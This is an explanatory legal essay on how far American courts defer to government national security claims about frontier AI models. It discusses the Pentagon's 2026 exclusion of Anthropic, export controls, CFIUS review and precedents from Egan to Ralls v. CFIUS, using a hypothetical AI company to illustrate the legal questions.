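# How much deference courts give to national security claims about AI

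## What does it mean for a court to defer to a national security claim?

In American law, a court defers when it gives weight to another body's judgment instead of deciding the question afresh. Judges routinely defer to juries on which witness is telling the truth and to environmental agencies on how much of a pollutant a river can absorb. They tend to defer most when the government says national security is at stake.

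The issue reached artificial intelligence in 2026, when the Pentagon excluded Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, and two federal courts came to opposite conclusions about whether it could. In June, an export-control order led Anthropic to withdraw two of its models. Both disputes concerned frontier models, meaning AI models at or near the highest level of general capability available at the time. Officials who restrict such a model may know things about foreign threats that no judge knows, but they may also be mistaken or acting on a grudge. Judges will never catch a bad security claim if they accept them all, but working out each claim from scratch would mean doing the Defense Department's job.

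In the Brennan Center's *Courts Have Been Hiding Behind National Security for Too Long*, the Stanford law professor Shirin Sinnar describes three ways courts defer to national security claims. A court may decline to hear a case, or some of the claims in it. It may hear the case but apply a more lenient test than usual. Or it may apply the usual test but simply accept the government's account of the facts. This last form is the hardest to spot because the opinion reads like any other.

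### Who can restrict an AI company, and what a court can do about it

No American agency has a general power to license AI models, so the government mostly restricts them through powers that Congress wrote for other purposes. An executive order of June 2026 set up a "voluntary framework" for reviewing frontier models. The legal site Just Security argued that the administration could not lawfully have made the framework compulsory without authority from an existing or new statute. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the framework is voluntary in name only.

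The president can tell federal agencies to stop using a company's products and, under emergency statutes, can block dealings with foreign parties. The Commerce Department controls exports, which can include giving a foreign national in the United States access to certain software or technical knowledge. The Department of Defense, which the government now calls the Department of War, can shut a supplier out of its contracts and subcontracts through a supply chain risk designation, a formal finding that someone might sabotage or manipulate the supplier's product. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, or CFIUS, reviews foreign acquisitions of American businesses for security risks. It can attach conditions to a deal, and the president can block the deal or order the buyer to sell. CFIUS review affects only companies with a foreign buyer or investor, while export controls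 can bind a company that has never sold anything to the government.

A company that sues can ask the court to declare the action unlawful, to vacate it (cancel its legal effect), or to issue an injunction, an order that officials can be held in contempt for disobeying. The court may also send the decision back to the agency for a better explanation, sometimes leaving the restriction in force in the meantime. A win gives the company only limited protection. After a federal court in California ruled for Anthropic in August 2026, MeriTalk, a news outlet on government technology, reported that the Pentagon remained free to switch to another AI provider by lawful means. An agency that loses because it explained its decision poorly can often impose the same restriction again with better reasons.

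### Four questions a judge may face

Deference is easier to understand once we specify what the judge is deferring about. In a hypothetical case, Heron Labs makes a model that is very good at finding flaws in software. A statute lets the Commerce Department restrict "exports of technology" that threaten national security, and the department uses it to bar Heron from letting any foreign national use the model.

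Courts must decide for themselves what the law permits, including whether answering a foreigner's question over the internet is an "export of technology." The Supreme Court held in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) that this is required by the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the general US law on how agencies act and how courts review them. The department's reading may inform the court but cannot bind it. However, Congress sometimes uses words such as "appropriate" or "reasonable" to give an agency discretion, and the judge must then determine the limits of that discretion and check that the agency reasoned its way to a decision within them. "Threaten national security" could well be such a phrase.

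The Supreme Court noted in the same case that courts review an agency's factfinding deferentially under the APA. Suppose the department's file reports that the model broke into a replica of a power company's network in nine of twenty government tests. The judge will not rerun the tests, but she can check whether the file contains a test report and whether the number in it matches the one the department gave her.

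The department also predicts that a foreign intelligence service would use the model against American power companies within a year. This is a predictive judgment, an official's forecast of what may happen. Courts usually review forecasts more lightly than findings about the past because no document can prove them yet, but even light review has limits. Just Security recounts that in litigation over sending the National Guard into American cities, lower courts gave the president significant deference on whether conditions justified the troops, but still concluded, at least preliminarily, that his determination was not "a colorable assessment of the facts and law".

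The last question is whether the remedy fits the danger. Heron's ban covers a Canadian hospital that uses the model to plan nurses' shifts. Switching off the hacking functions for foreign users might have met the threat with much less disruption. How closely a judge examines this depends mainly on the statute and on whether a constitutional right is at stake. Some statutes make the question unavoidable. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, at issue in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), requires an agency head to find in writing that excluding a supplier is necessary and that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available".

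The judge in the Heron case could interpret the statute entirely for herself, check the test results against the file, largely accept the forecast about foreign spies, and still send the order back because the department had not considered a narrower one. Saying only that she "deferred" or "refused to defer" would leave out most of what she did.

### Capability, supplier and access claims

The government can also mean different things when it calls an AI model dangerous. In a capability claim, the danger is what the model can do, whoever made it, such as the ability of Heron's model to break into power networks. In a supplier claim, the danger is that the product's maker, or someone who controls the maker, might misuse it. Heron's owners, for example, might plant a hidden flaw in the copy they sell to the Army. In an access claim, the danger is who could obtain or use the product, such as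 foreign spies who might sign up for an account.

The Pentagon's case against Anthropic was a supplier claim. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), the government conceded that the company's technology was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" AI model, so the remaining question was whether officials could trust the company. The June order was mainly an access claim, since it barred foreigners from using Claude Fable 5. The Brennan Center (2026) described it as a chaotic federal ban. Access claims usually depend on a capability claim, because there is little reason to restrict who uses a harmless product.

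The distinction matters because each kind of claim requires different evidence. Anyone with access to a model can test a claim about its capabilities by running it, and its maker may know as much about them as the government does. A claim about a supplier depends on its people, ownership and intentions, so finding no problems in the product proves little. To assess a claim about access, a judge needs to know who the likely users are and whether the safeguards against them work.

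A precedent about one kind of national security claim does not automatically apply to another. A court that accepts the intelligence agencies' view of a foreign owner's loyalties does so because those agencies have sources that judges lack. That decision is weak authority for accepting the Commerce Department's view of how well a model writes code, since the company that built the model may have the best evidence. With capability claims, if a rival's model can do the same things, an agency that restricts only one of the two also needs to explain why.

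### The legal tests

Companies challenging an agency most often invoke arbitrary-and-capricious review. The U.S. Code's *Scope of review* provision, part of the APA, directs courts to "hold unlawful and set aside" agency action found to be "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion, or otherwise not in accordance with law". The judge asks whether the agency considered the relevant factors and gave a genuine, reasoned explanation that its evidence supports. The leading statement of this test comes from a 1983 Supreme Court case about car seatbelts, *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm*. An agency fails if, among other things, it ignored an important side of the problem or gave an explanation that conflicts with its own evidence, but not merely because the judge would have chosen differently.

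The judge normally works from the administrative record, the documents the agency had when it made its decision. Officials usually cannot defend a decision with reasons they came up with after being sued, so when a document was written can matter as much as what it says. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the Pentagon's record on Anthropic "slim." It noted that the government's entire rationale was in a four-page memorandum, which officials wrote after two of the three challenged actions.

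Courts judge constitutional claims by separate tests, at three levels of strictness. They apply rational basis review to ordinary economic rules. This test requires only a rational connection to a legitimate aim, and the government nearly always wins. Intermediate scrutiny, which applies to rules about when and where people may speak, for example, requires an important aim and a close fit between the aim and the rule. Strict scrutiny, the usual test for a law that restricts speech because of its content, requires a compelling aim and narrowly tailored means. The level that applies to an AI restriction can depend on whether a model's code or answers count as speech, which lawyers dispute.

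A court can apply a strict test and still defer to the government, because the government can pass the test if the court takes its factual claims on trust. Sinnar's Brennan Center essay cites *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*, in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on supporting terrorist groups even as applied to speech about their lawful activities, partly because it accepted the government's judgment that any contribution helps such groups commit violence.

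Procedural due process is the Fifth Amendment right to notice and a chance to respond when the government takes away liberty or property. Courts decide how much notice and what kind of chance are required by weighing three factors, which Justice Lewis Powell set out for the Supreme Court in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). The factors are the private interest at stake; the risk that the existing procedure will take it away by mistake, along with how much extra safeguards would help; and the government's interest, including the cost and trouble of those safeguards. Officials had stopped Eldridge's disability payments after reviewing a questionnaire and medical reports, and he argued that they owed him a hearing first. He lost because he would receive full back payment if he won later, and because his case depended on medical reports, which people can dispute well enough on paper. Powell contrasted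 this with welfare cases, where the decision often depends on whether a witness is believable.

An AI company's position differs on both points. If it loses its customers for a year and then wins in court, the APA gives it no damages for the loss. Written submissions may be enough to contest a capability claim that rests on test results, but a supplier claim can depend on whether officials should trust the people who run the company, which is much closer to judging a witness's credibility. The government can cite secrecy and urgency on the other side. Congress sometimes decides in advance how to balance these interests. Under the 2018 supply chain law, as the D.C. Circuit explained, the agency must ordinarily notify a supplier and hear its response before deciding to exclude it, but if an urgent security interest requires immediate action, the agency may act first and hear the supplier "as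 soon as practicable" afterwards.

### Why judges defer

Spaulding, Bellinger and colleagues (2026) trace deference to the executive on security back to the Civil War in *The National Security Case for Judicial Review*, a statement by sixteen former security officials and judges. The usual reasons for deferring are expertise, secrecy, speed and political accountability. Few people on either side of the argument want courts to defer completely or not at all. For instance, the law professor Robert Chesney offered a theoretical justification for deferring to the government on facts in *National Security Fact Deference* (2009), but only in limited circumstances.

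The argument from expertise is that courts should defer because the executive employs analysts who spend their careers on foreign threats, while a judge may see one such case in a decade. This argument applies best to forecasts and hardly at all to the meaning of statutes, where the Supreme Court found that agencies have "no special competence". Spaulding and colleagues reply that a court can still ask whether the government used its experts.

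A separate worry is that a lawsuit might expose a secret source or method, and a judge who orders disclosure cannot undo it. The reply is that federal judges already handle classified evidence in criminal trials and in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, under procedures that Congress designed for this purpose.

The argument that courts should defer because the executive can act quickly goes back to Alexander Hamilton. The University of Virginia School of Law's account of the debate quotes his remark that a single executive brings "[d]ecision, activity, secrecy, and dispatch", qualities that courts are not designed to have. Critics answer that an emergency may justify acting before a hearing, but not never explaining the action afterwards.

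In the Anthropic dispute, the Pentagon's supporters stressed accountability most as a reason for deference. Voters can remove a president who misjudges a threat, but not a federal judge or a company's chief executive. Joel Thayer (2026) wrote in the America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that those "most accountable to the American people" should set the terms of war. He also argued that a vendor's power to withhold critical technology creates a risk even if the vendor intends no sabotage. In *The Supreme Court Goes to War*, Edwin Meese and Stimson (2019) accused the justices of substituting their preferred policies for the judgment of the elected branches. The main reply, which Spaulding and colleagues also make, is that the press, the public and elected officials cannot hold the executive to account if they are misinformed or afraid of retaliation.

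## How far has the Supreme Court told judges to defer?

No single Supreme Court case fixes how much deference a national security claim deserves, and government lawyers cite different rulings from the people suing the government. Overall, the Court has mostly told judges to defer to the executive's facts and forecasts, but to decide for themselves what the law means and whether officials have respected people's rights. The difficult cases are those in which the question of rights depends on a forecast.

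### The rulings the government relies on

Thomas Egan was a laborer at a Navy submarine facility. The Navy refused him a security clearance because of his criminal record and past drinking, so he lost his job, which required one. He appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' complaints. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the board could not review the Navy's reasons for refusing the clearance. The board could review only related questions, such as whether the Navy could have moved Egan to a less sensitive job.

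Justice Harry Blackmun reasoned that a clearance decision is a prediction about how someone will behave, and that people experienced in protecting secrets should make it. Later courts repeat his statement that "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise," courts have traditionally been reluctant to intrude on the executive in military and national security affairs. That condition leaves Congress free to order judicial review. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, appears to have omitted the condition when it quoted the sentence in 1990, judging by an excerpt on the website of Alexi, a legal research service.

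Later courts and officials have applied *Egan* well beyond its facts. In *Judicial Interpretations of Egan*, a study for the Law Library of Congress, Fisher (2009) argued that the case began as a question about what Congress had intended, yet officials and scholars often cite it for broad and even unchecked presidential power. In one extension, described in the D.C. Circuit's *Ronnie Foote v. Ernest Moniz*, several people sued under the federal law against job discrimination after the Justice Department found them ineligible for security clearances. The appeals court refused to review the department's decision because it rested on the same kind of "predictive judgment" as in *Egan*.

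A claim that an AI company is a risky supplier resembles a clearance decision, since in both cases officials must predict whether someone will abuse their trust. But Egan wanted access to the government's own secrets, which nobody has a right to see, while an AI company may also be defending its business with private customers.

*Winter v. NRDC* (2008) concerned Navy training exercises off southern California that used sonar to find submarines. Environmental groups argued that the noise harmed whales and other marine mammals, and a lower court let the exercises continue only on certain conditions. The Navy objected to two of them, which required it to switch off the sonar whenever a marine mammal came within 2,200 yards and to turn it down in water that carried sound unusually far. Senior officers swore that these two conditions would spoil the training.

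The lower court had imposed the conditions through a preliminary injunction, a temporary order before trial. According to Justia's *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc*, a court deciding whether to grant one must consider whether the plaintiff is likely to win, whether it will suffer irreparable harm without the order, which side would suffer more, and what the public interest favors. The Supreme Court lifted both conditions without deciding whether the Navy had broken environmental law. It told judges to defer to "the professional judgment of military authorities" about how important a particular military interest is, but added that such interests do not always prevail. The Navy expected to finish the exercises before any trial, so the environmental groups had effectively lost. An AI company that asks a court to suspend a restriction before trial faces the same test, and could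 lose at this stage even if the restriction later proves unlawful.

Both sides quote *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). A human rights group wanted to teach the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK) how to settle disputes through international law and petition the United Nations. The secretary of state had designated the PKK a terrorist organization in 1997, so the group could have been prosecuted for giving "material support" to terrorism. It argued that the ban on such support violated its freedom of speech.

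In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*, Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that security concerns "do not warrant abdication of the judicial role" and that the Court does not defer to the government's reading of the First Amendment. He accordingly rejected the government's argument that the law regulated conduct and needed to meet only intermediate scrutiny. He applied a more demanding test because whether the group broke the law depended on what it said to the PKK.

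He did defer to the government on whether peaceful training would help a terrorist group commit violence. Courts have a marked "lack of competence" in collecting evidence and drawing inferences about security, he wrote, so the government need not prove every step in its reasoning. He relied on findings by Congress and a sworn statement from a State Department official. He reasoned that the PKK might negotiate only to buy time, or might win relief money from the United Nations and spend it on weapons.

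The government won six to three, according to SCOTUSblog's *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*. Justice Stephen Breyer, in dissent, also applied a strict test but found no adequate evidence that teaching peaceful advocacy would have these effects. The two sides therefore disagreed mainly over how much proof to require for a factual inference. Roberts said the ruling did not cover independent speech, and he did not suggest that Congress could impose the same ban on support for domestic organizations.

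In *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), the Supreme Court upheld a proclamation restricting entry by nationals of several countries, most with Muslim majorities. President Trump had called during his campaign for a "total and complete shutdown of Muslims entering the United States," and the challengers argued that security was a pretext. Roberts, again writing for the majority, considered the president's statements but assumed that the lenient rational basis test applied. He wrote that judges cannot substitute their "own assessment for the Executive's predictive judgments."

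The administration supported its forecast with a review by several agencies of the information-sharing practices of countries around the world. The 12-page proclamation was more detailed than any earlier order under the same statute. It required officials to reconsider the restrictions every 180 days and let individuals apply for waivers. The dissenters pointed out that the Department of Homeland Security's final report was only 17 pages long, but Roberts replied that one could tell little about the report's substance from its length.

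He also relied on two features of immigration law that an AI case may lack. The immigration statute, in his words, "exudes deference to the President in every clause," and courts have left the admission of foreigners largely to Congress and the president for more than a century. An order that stops foreigners from using an AI model is closer to that tradition than one that excludes an American supplier, but foreigners can send questions to a computer in Virginia without entering the United States.

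### The rulings that limit deference

During the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the nation's steel mills to keep a strike from cutting off supplies to the troops. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Court ruled against him without disputing that the army needed steel. Neither the Constitution nor any statute gave the president power to take the mills, and Congress had considered and rejected a seizure power five years earlier. Justice Robert Jackson's concurrence has become more influential than the majority opinion. He wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized an action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the president acts against its will.

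In *United States v. Robel* (1967), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that made it a crime for Communist Party members to work in defense facilities. The case concerned Eugene Robel, a party member who worked as a machinist at a Seattle shipyard. Chief Justice Earl Warren accepted that Congress could try to keep saboteurs out of such places. But he found that the law violated the freedom of association because it covered every job, however harmless, and every member, including those who were inactive or disagreed with the party's unlawful aims. He wrote that the government could not use the "war power" as a "talismanic incantation" to justify whatever it liked.

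Less than four months after *Egan*, the Court decided another dismissal case, *Webster v. Doe* (1988). The Central Intelligence Agency had fired a covert electronics technician after he disclosed that he was gay. By statute, the director could dismiss any agency employee whenever he "shall deem" it "necessary or advisable in the interests of the United States." The Court held that this wording gave judges no standard for reviewing the dismissal under the Administrative Procedure Act, because the law made the director's own opinion decisive. However, it allowed the technician to pursue his constitutional claims, because Congress had not clearly barred courts from hearing them, and a law that kept them out of every court would raise a serious constitutional question.

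*Hamdi v. Rumsfeld* (2004) concerned how far courts should defer to the government's factual claims about a particular person. The military was holding Yaser Hamdi, a US citizen captured in Afghanistan, as an enemy combatant without charge. The government relied on a short statement by a Pentagon official and argued that a court should ask, at most, whether "some evidence" supported it. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, writing for four justices, agreed that Congress had authorized the detention of enemy fighters. But she wrote that "a state of war is not a blank check for the President" and, using the three factors from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, concluded that Hamdi must have notice of the factual basis for his detention and a fair chance to rebut it before a neutral decision-maker.

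O'Connor still let the government use hearsay if better evidence was not available, and she let a court presume that the government's evidence was correct as long as Hamdi had a fair opportunity to prove otherwise. Two other justices, who thought the detention unauthorized, joined in ordering that he get at least that opportunity. For an AI company, this suggests that a court could hold something less than a full trial without simply taking the Pentagon's word.

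*Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) is the main modern ruling on contrived reasons, though it did not involve security. Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross wanted the 2020 census to ask about citizenship and said the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce the Voting Rights Act. Records showed that he had wanted the question since early in his tenure and that his staff had looked for an agency to request it. Chief Justice Roberts found that the evidence could support adding the question, but that the voting-rights reason "seems to have been contrived," and the Court sent the decision back to the Commerce Department.

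Courts do not normally investigate an official's motives, and Roberts acknowledged that officials may have unstated reasons alongside a genuine stated one. But he would not accept a stated reason that did not explain the decision at all, writing that judges need not "exhibit a naiveté from which ordinary citizens are free."

### Do the two lines conflict?

Most of these rulings are compatible because they answer different questions. In *Egan* and *Humanitarian Law Project*, the Court deferred to the government's forecasts of what a laborer or a terrorist group might do, and in *Winter* to naval officers' views of what training their crews needed. A judge can accept such judgments and still find that a president lacked the power to act, as in *Youngstown*, or that a detainee had no fair chance to contest the evidence, as in *Hamdi*. *Egan* and *Webster*, decided in the same year, are also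 compatible. Neither let anyone review the merits of a security judgment without Congress's permission, but *Webster* let courts hear constitutional claims.

The distinction fails when a right depends on a forecast. Heron Labs, the hypothetical AI company whose model the Commerce Department has closed to foreigners, might persuade a judge that the model's answers are protected speech, then argue that the department could have switched off only the hacking functions for foreign users. Officials might reply that foreign spies would soon find a way to switch them back on.

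A judge who followed *Robel* would ask why the ban had to cover a Canadian hospital. One who followed *Humanitarian Law Project* might accept the officials' forecast that nothing narrower would work, which would largely defeat Heron's objection. It would probably be better to assess the parts of the forecast separately. The government may well know more than Heron about whether foreign spies want the model, but Heron's engineers can test whether the lock works, so the government's expertise is a weaker reason to defer on that question.

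*Trump v. Hawaii* is harder to reconcile with the census case. Roberts wrote both majority opinions, a year apart, and in both cases the challengers had substantial evidence that the official reason was not the real one. The legal tests explain part of the difference. In the travel ban case, the government needed only a lawful reason that could plausibly account for the policy. The APA, however, requires an agency to disclose a genuine reason for its action. The president is not an "agency" under the APA, so that requirement does not apply to his own orders.

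An AI company with evidence of a grudge against it may therefore do better in court if a cabinet secretary signed the restriction than if the president did. This is odd, because a president can also act on a grudge. After the census case, officials in security disputes can still argue that gaps in their explanation protect secrets rather than hide their real reasons.

### Who decides what a security statute means

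Before 2024, courts deferred to agencies on the meaning of statutes as well as on facts. Under *Chevron U.S.A. v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), a court that found a statute ambiguous had to accept the agency's reading if it was reasonable, even if the court preferred another. *Loper Bright* ended that practice. A judge in the Heron case can therefore no longer accept the Commerce Department's view that answering a foreigner's question counts as "exports of technology" merely because the phrase is ambiguous and the view is reasonable. Earlier rulings that relied on *Chevron* remain precedents, however, so some old agency readings survive.

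The change may matter less for security law than for fishing rules, because the ruling preserves any discretion that Congress delegates, either by using flexible wording or by letting an agency define a term. Congress writes many security laws this way. The travel ban statute allows the president to suspend entry "for such period as he shall deem necessary," and a judge who reads those words independently will conclude that Congress let the president decide how long the ban lasts.

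The Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) shows how a company can win without disputing the threat. President Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits, then imposed tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). Once a president has declared an emergency over a foreign threat, this 1977 law lets the president block or regulate dealings in property in which foreigners have an interest. The government argued that no court could review the emergency declarations. The Court did not need to review them, because six justices held that IEEPA's power to "regulate" imports does not include a power to tax them, however serious the emergency.

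Those six justices disagreed about the reasoning. Roberts and Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett relied partly on the major questions doctrine, under which the executive must show clear authorization from Congress before using a power of vast economic or political significance. They refused to make an exception for emergency statutes, and Roberts quoted Robert Jackson's warning in *Youngstown* that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies." They also rejected an exception for foreign affairs, at least for tariffs. The other three justices in the majority thought ordinary statutory interpretation was enough. Only three justices supported the passage on exceptions, so lower courts do not have to follow it.

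The ruling may help AI companies less than its result suggests, because it concerned tariffs, which are taxes, and the Constitution gives the taxing power to Congress. Roberts accepted that Congress may intend to give a president "substantial authority and flexibility" in many other matters of foreign affairs or national security. The majority also said that IEEPA lets a president block imports and prohibit transactions, among other things, and it declined to define the limits of the power to regulate imports. A president who used the law to stop an American AI company from dealing with a Chinese buyer would have a much stronger legal case than one who used it to charge a fee on each sale. He would have more trouble using it against a sale between two American companies, because the law requires a foreign interest in the property.

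### When Congress limits review, or limits the president

*Mullin v. Doe*, decided on June 25, 2026, concerned Temporary Protected Status, which lets people from countries in crisis live and work in the United States. The secretary of homeland security had ended the status for Syrians and Haitians. A federal judge in New York had found that the Syrian decision was probably unlawful and arbitrary. The Supreme Court reversed without deciding whether the judge was right, because the statute allows "no judicial review of any determination" to end a country's status.

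Justice Samuel Alito's majority opinion applied this bar to complaints about procedure as well as substance. In dissent, Justice Elena Kagan thought that courts could still enforce the steps Congress had made mandatory, according to a summary by the law firm Dorsey & Whitney (2026). The majority did consider the Haitians' claim of racial discrimination. It assumed that a strict test applied, but found that the officials' statements could rest on race-neutral views about immigration. Justice Clarence Thomas would have barred this constitutional claim too.

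Guttentag (2026), in *Sanitized and Unreviewable*, called the decision a blow to judicial review. At oral argument, Roberts had suggested that the government's position was a "significant expansion of Trump v. Hawaii" because these immigrants were already in the country (NTD, *Supreme Court Seems Split Over End of Temporary Deportation Protections*), but he joined Alito's opinion in full. The Court's ruling on the review bar rests on the wording of one immigration statute, so it does not stop an AI company from challenging a restriction in court unless the law behind the restriction has a similar clause.

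Four days later, the Court ruled against the president over his attempt to fire Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. By law he can remove a governor only "for cause." According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), five justices upheld that limit and held that he must give a governor notice and a hearing before removing one. Roberts and Justice Brett Kavanaugh were in the majority in both cases. The Cook case did not involve national security. Semafor's *Supreme Court says Trump can't fire Fed governor* quotes Kavanaugh as cautioning that the "interim ruling" did not settle whether Trump could lawfully remove her.

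## What did Ralls v. CFIUS decide, and what did it leave alone?

*Ralls v. CFIUS* is the leading case on what the government must tell a company before taking its property on national security grounds. In 2014 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, held that the company has a right to see the unclassified evidence against it and to respond. The court did not consider whether the company was a threat. In August 2026 the same court applied the rule to a Chinese sensor maker, and the California court that ruled for Anthropic later that month drew on both decisions.

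### Four wind farms near a Navy range

Ralls Corporation was an American company owned by two Chinese nationals, both executives at Sany, a Chinese manufacturer. It developed wind farms to show off Sany's turbines. In March 2012, Ralls bought four companies that held the land rights, permits and power contracts for four planned wind farms in Oregon. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson (2014) wrote in *Ralls Corporation v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* that the sites were in and around restricted airspace that the US Navy used for training and bombing. One site was inside the airspace and remained there after Ralls moved it at the Navy's request.

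Companies did not have to tell CFIUS about a purchase, and Ralls had not. It filed a notice in June, after CFIUS warned that the Defense Department would otherwise start a review. Ralls answered questions and gave a presentation, but it said nobody told it what the concern was. In July and August, CFIUS ordered it to stop building, clear the sites and stay away from them. On September 28, President Barack Obama ordered Ralls to sell the four companies within 90 days, citing "credible evidence" that it might threaten national security.

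Neither CFIUS nor the president showed Ralls any of that evidence. The government's lawyer later conceded that other foreign-owned turbines already stood near the same airspace, so location alone could not explain the order. The president's finding suggests that the order rested on a supplier claim about what the owners might do with the sites, but Ralls had to guess at the details.

Ralls sued, and the trial judge, Amy Berman Jackson, dismissed its claims in two stages. In February 2013 she held that the CFIUS statute barred her from reviewing the merits of the president's order, and that the dispute over CFIUS's own orders was moot because the president had revoked them when he issued his. That left the claim that the president had violated procedural due process. In October, Jackson (2013) dismissed that claim too, in *Ralls Corporation v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United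 States*. She reasoned that Ralls had bought the companies knowing that a president might undo the purchase, and had passed up the chance to ask CFIUS beforehand. In any case, she thought Ralls's meetings with officials had given it enough of a hearing.

### Why Ralls won its appeal

Section 721 of the Defense Production Act, the law behind CFIUS, provides that the president's decision to block a deal and the findings behind it "shall not be subject to judicial review." The government argued that this barred review of the president's choice not to tell Ralls more. Henderson disagreed, because courts do not read a statute as barring constitutional claims without "clear and convincing" evidence that Congress intended this. She thought the wording most naturally covered the final decision to block a deal, and she found nothing in the legislative history about constitutional challenges to the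 procedure before it.

She relied partly on a 1977 ruling about a commission that compensated Micronesians for injuries in the Second World War. A statute made the commission's decisions "final and conclusive for all purposes," but the D.C. Circuit still heard a claimant's complaint that the commission had used secret evidence.

*Mullin v. Doe* probably leaves the reasoning in *Ralls* intact, because the majority barred complaints about procedure but still considered a constitutional claim. A company facing a similar bar would therefore be safer arguing that officials violated the Constitution than that they skipped a step the statute requires.

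The government also called the dispute a political question, one that the Constitution leaves to the elected branches. Henderson replied that Ralls wanted only to see the evidence and answer it before the president decided. Ralls was not asking the court to rule on whether its purchase threatened national security, or whether blocking it was the right response, she wrote. The court had made a similar distinction in 1999, in a case about a group the State Department had designated a foreign terrorist organization. Judges could review whether the group was foreign and whether it engaged in terrorism, but not whether it threatened national security.

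Ralls also had to show that it had lost liberty or property. The companies, land rights and contracts it bought became its property under Oregon law the day the purchase closed. Henderson rejected the argument that the risk of a presidential veto made these rights too uncertain to protect. If that were so, the government could escape due process by announcing in advance that it might take property. Ralls had not given up its rights by failing to ask for approval first, because the CFIUS rules let companies file after a deal had closed.

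She distinguished *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), in which a company had obtained a legal claim on Iranian assets under a government license. Officials could revoke the license at any time, so the company's interest was conditional from the start.

To decide what procedure Ralls should have had, Henderson quoted the three factors from *Mathews v. Eldridge* but relied mainly on two earlier cases about terrorist designations, which cut a group off from its American bank accounts. In *National Council of Resistance of Iran v. Department of State* (2001), the secretary of state had designated two organizations as a single terrorist group, and the property at stake included one small bank account. The D.C. Circuit held that the secretary must tell a group once she has tentatively decided to designate it, show it the unclassified material, and let it respond at least in writing. She could designate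 the group before taking these steps only if she showed a specific need to do so.

The second case, from 2010, concerned the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, which had asked the State Department to take it off the list of foreign terrorist organizations. The department let the group submit evidence but did not show it the unclassified record until after refusing the request. The court held that the department should have shown the group that record before deciding.

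Henderson saw no reason to give Ralls less. The company had lost property worth $6 million. Its meetings with CFIUS did not make up for the missing evidence, because it could not address concerns that nobody had explained. She did not ask whether a better hearing would have changed the president's mind.

However, the court held that due process does not require the government to disclose classified evidence. The 2001 decision had called such material "within the privilege and prerogative of the executive," and the court would not force officials to breach the security they were supposed to protect. The government had relied on both classified and unclassified evidence against Ralls, so a company in that position could receive all the unclassified evidence and still not see the most important evidence against it.

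### What the court left alone

The D.C. Circuit did not review whether the wind farms were a threat, cancel the president's order, or require him to explain his thinking on sensitive questions. It also said that a fair procedure at the CFIUS stage would be enough, so a president need not hold a separate hearing.

The appeals court did revive Ralls's challenge to CFIUS's own orders. Such orders last at most 90 days before they lapse or the president takes over, which is too little time for a company to get one reviewed by the Supreme Court. The appeals court sent the challenge back to Jackson without deciding whether the orders were lawful. It also left her to decide whether executive privilege, which protects some confidential government communications, covered any of the unclassified documents.

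In November 2014, CFIUS gave Ralls 3,487 pages of documents. It claimed privilege over parts of only two documents, according to Mondaq's *US Government Produces Unclassified Documents in Litigation Regarding CFIUS Review*. The order to sell remained in effect despite the disclosure.

The two sides settled a year later. Ralls still had to sell, but it could sell to a buyer the government had previously opposed, as Welitzkin (2015) reported in *Lawsuit settlement seen as unlikely to affect CFIUS*. fDi Intelligence, citing Chinese state television, identified the buyer as an Atlanta physician of Chinese origin. According to Martin (2015) in *CFIUS*, Ralls also said it would be able to use Sany turbines in its other American projects.

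The government also had reason to settle. Steptoe's *Ralls and US Government Settle Only CFIUS Suit in History* points out that Jackson might have ruled that CFIUS could not issue binding orders without the president. Such a ruling would have weakened CFIUS in every later negotiation, because companies would have known that it needed the president's support to impose its terms.

### How Congress changed the rules in 2018

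The Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act of 2018 (FIRRMA) expanded CFIUS's powers and changed where companies can sue. The president's decisions to block deals remain unreviewable. The law firm Quinn Emanuel explains that a company with any other challenge must file it directly in the D.C. Circuit, not before a trial judge as Ralls did. If the court needs classified material to decide the case, the government submits it for in camera, ex parte review, which means the judges read it privately and the other side does not see it. Congress did not clearly bar constitutional claims, even though *Ralls* had shown that courts would hear them unless it did.

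A dispute over Jupiter Systems, an American maker of video display equipment, tested these rules in 2026. Suirui, a Chinese company, had bought Jupiter in 2020 without telling CFIUS. In July 2025, President Trump ordered Suirui to sell Jupiter. This was only the seventh time a president had unwound a deal on national security grounds, according to The Wire China's *Behind the Screens* (2026). Suirui missed the deadline, so the Justice Department sued to enforce the order.

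Suirui and Jupiter argued that CFIUS had given them only a summary of its evidence when *Ralls* required the unclassified record itself. The government replied that FIRRMA barred a trial court from considering this defense. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Department of Justice's First Lawsuit Enforcing a Presidential Order* (2026), the judge rejected the government's reading of the statute but found that the companies had received enough information. CFIUS's letters had disclosed its concerns and the unclassified evidence behind them, and the companies had been able to respond. The judge put Jupiter under the control of a court-appointed receiver while the case continued.

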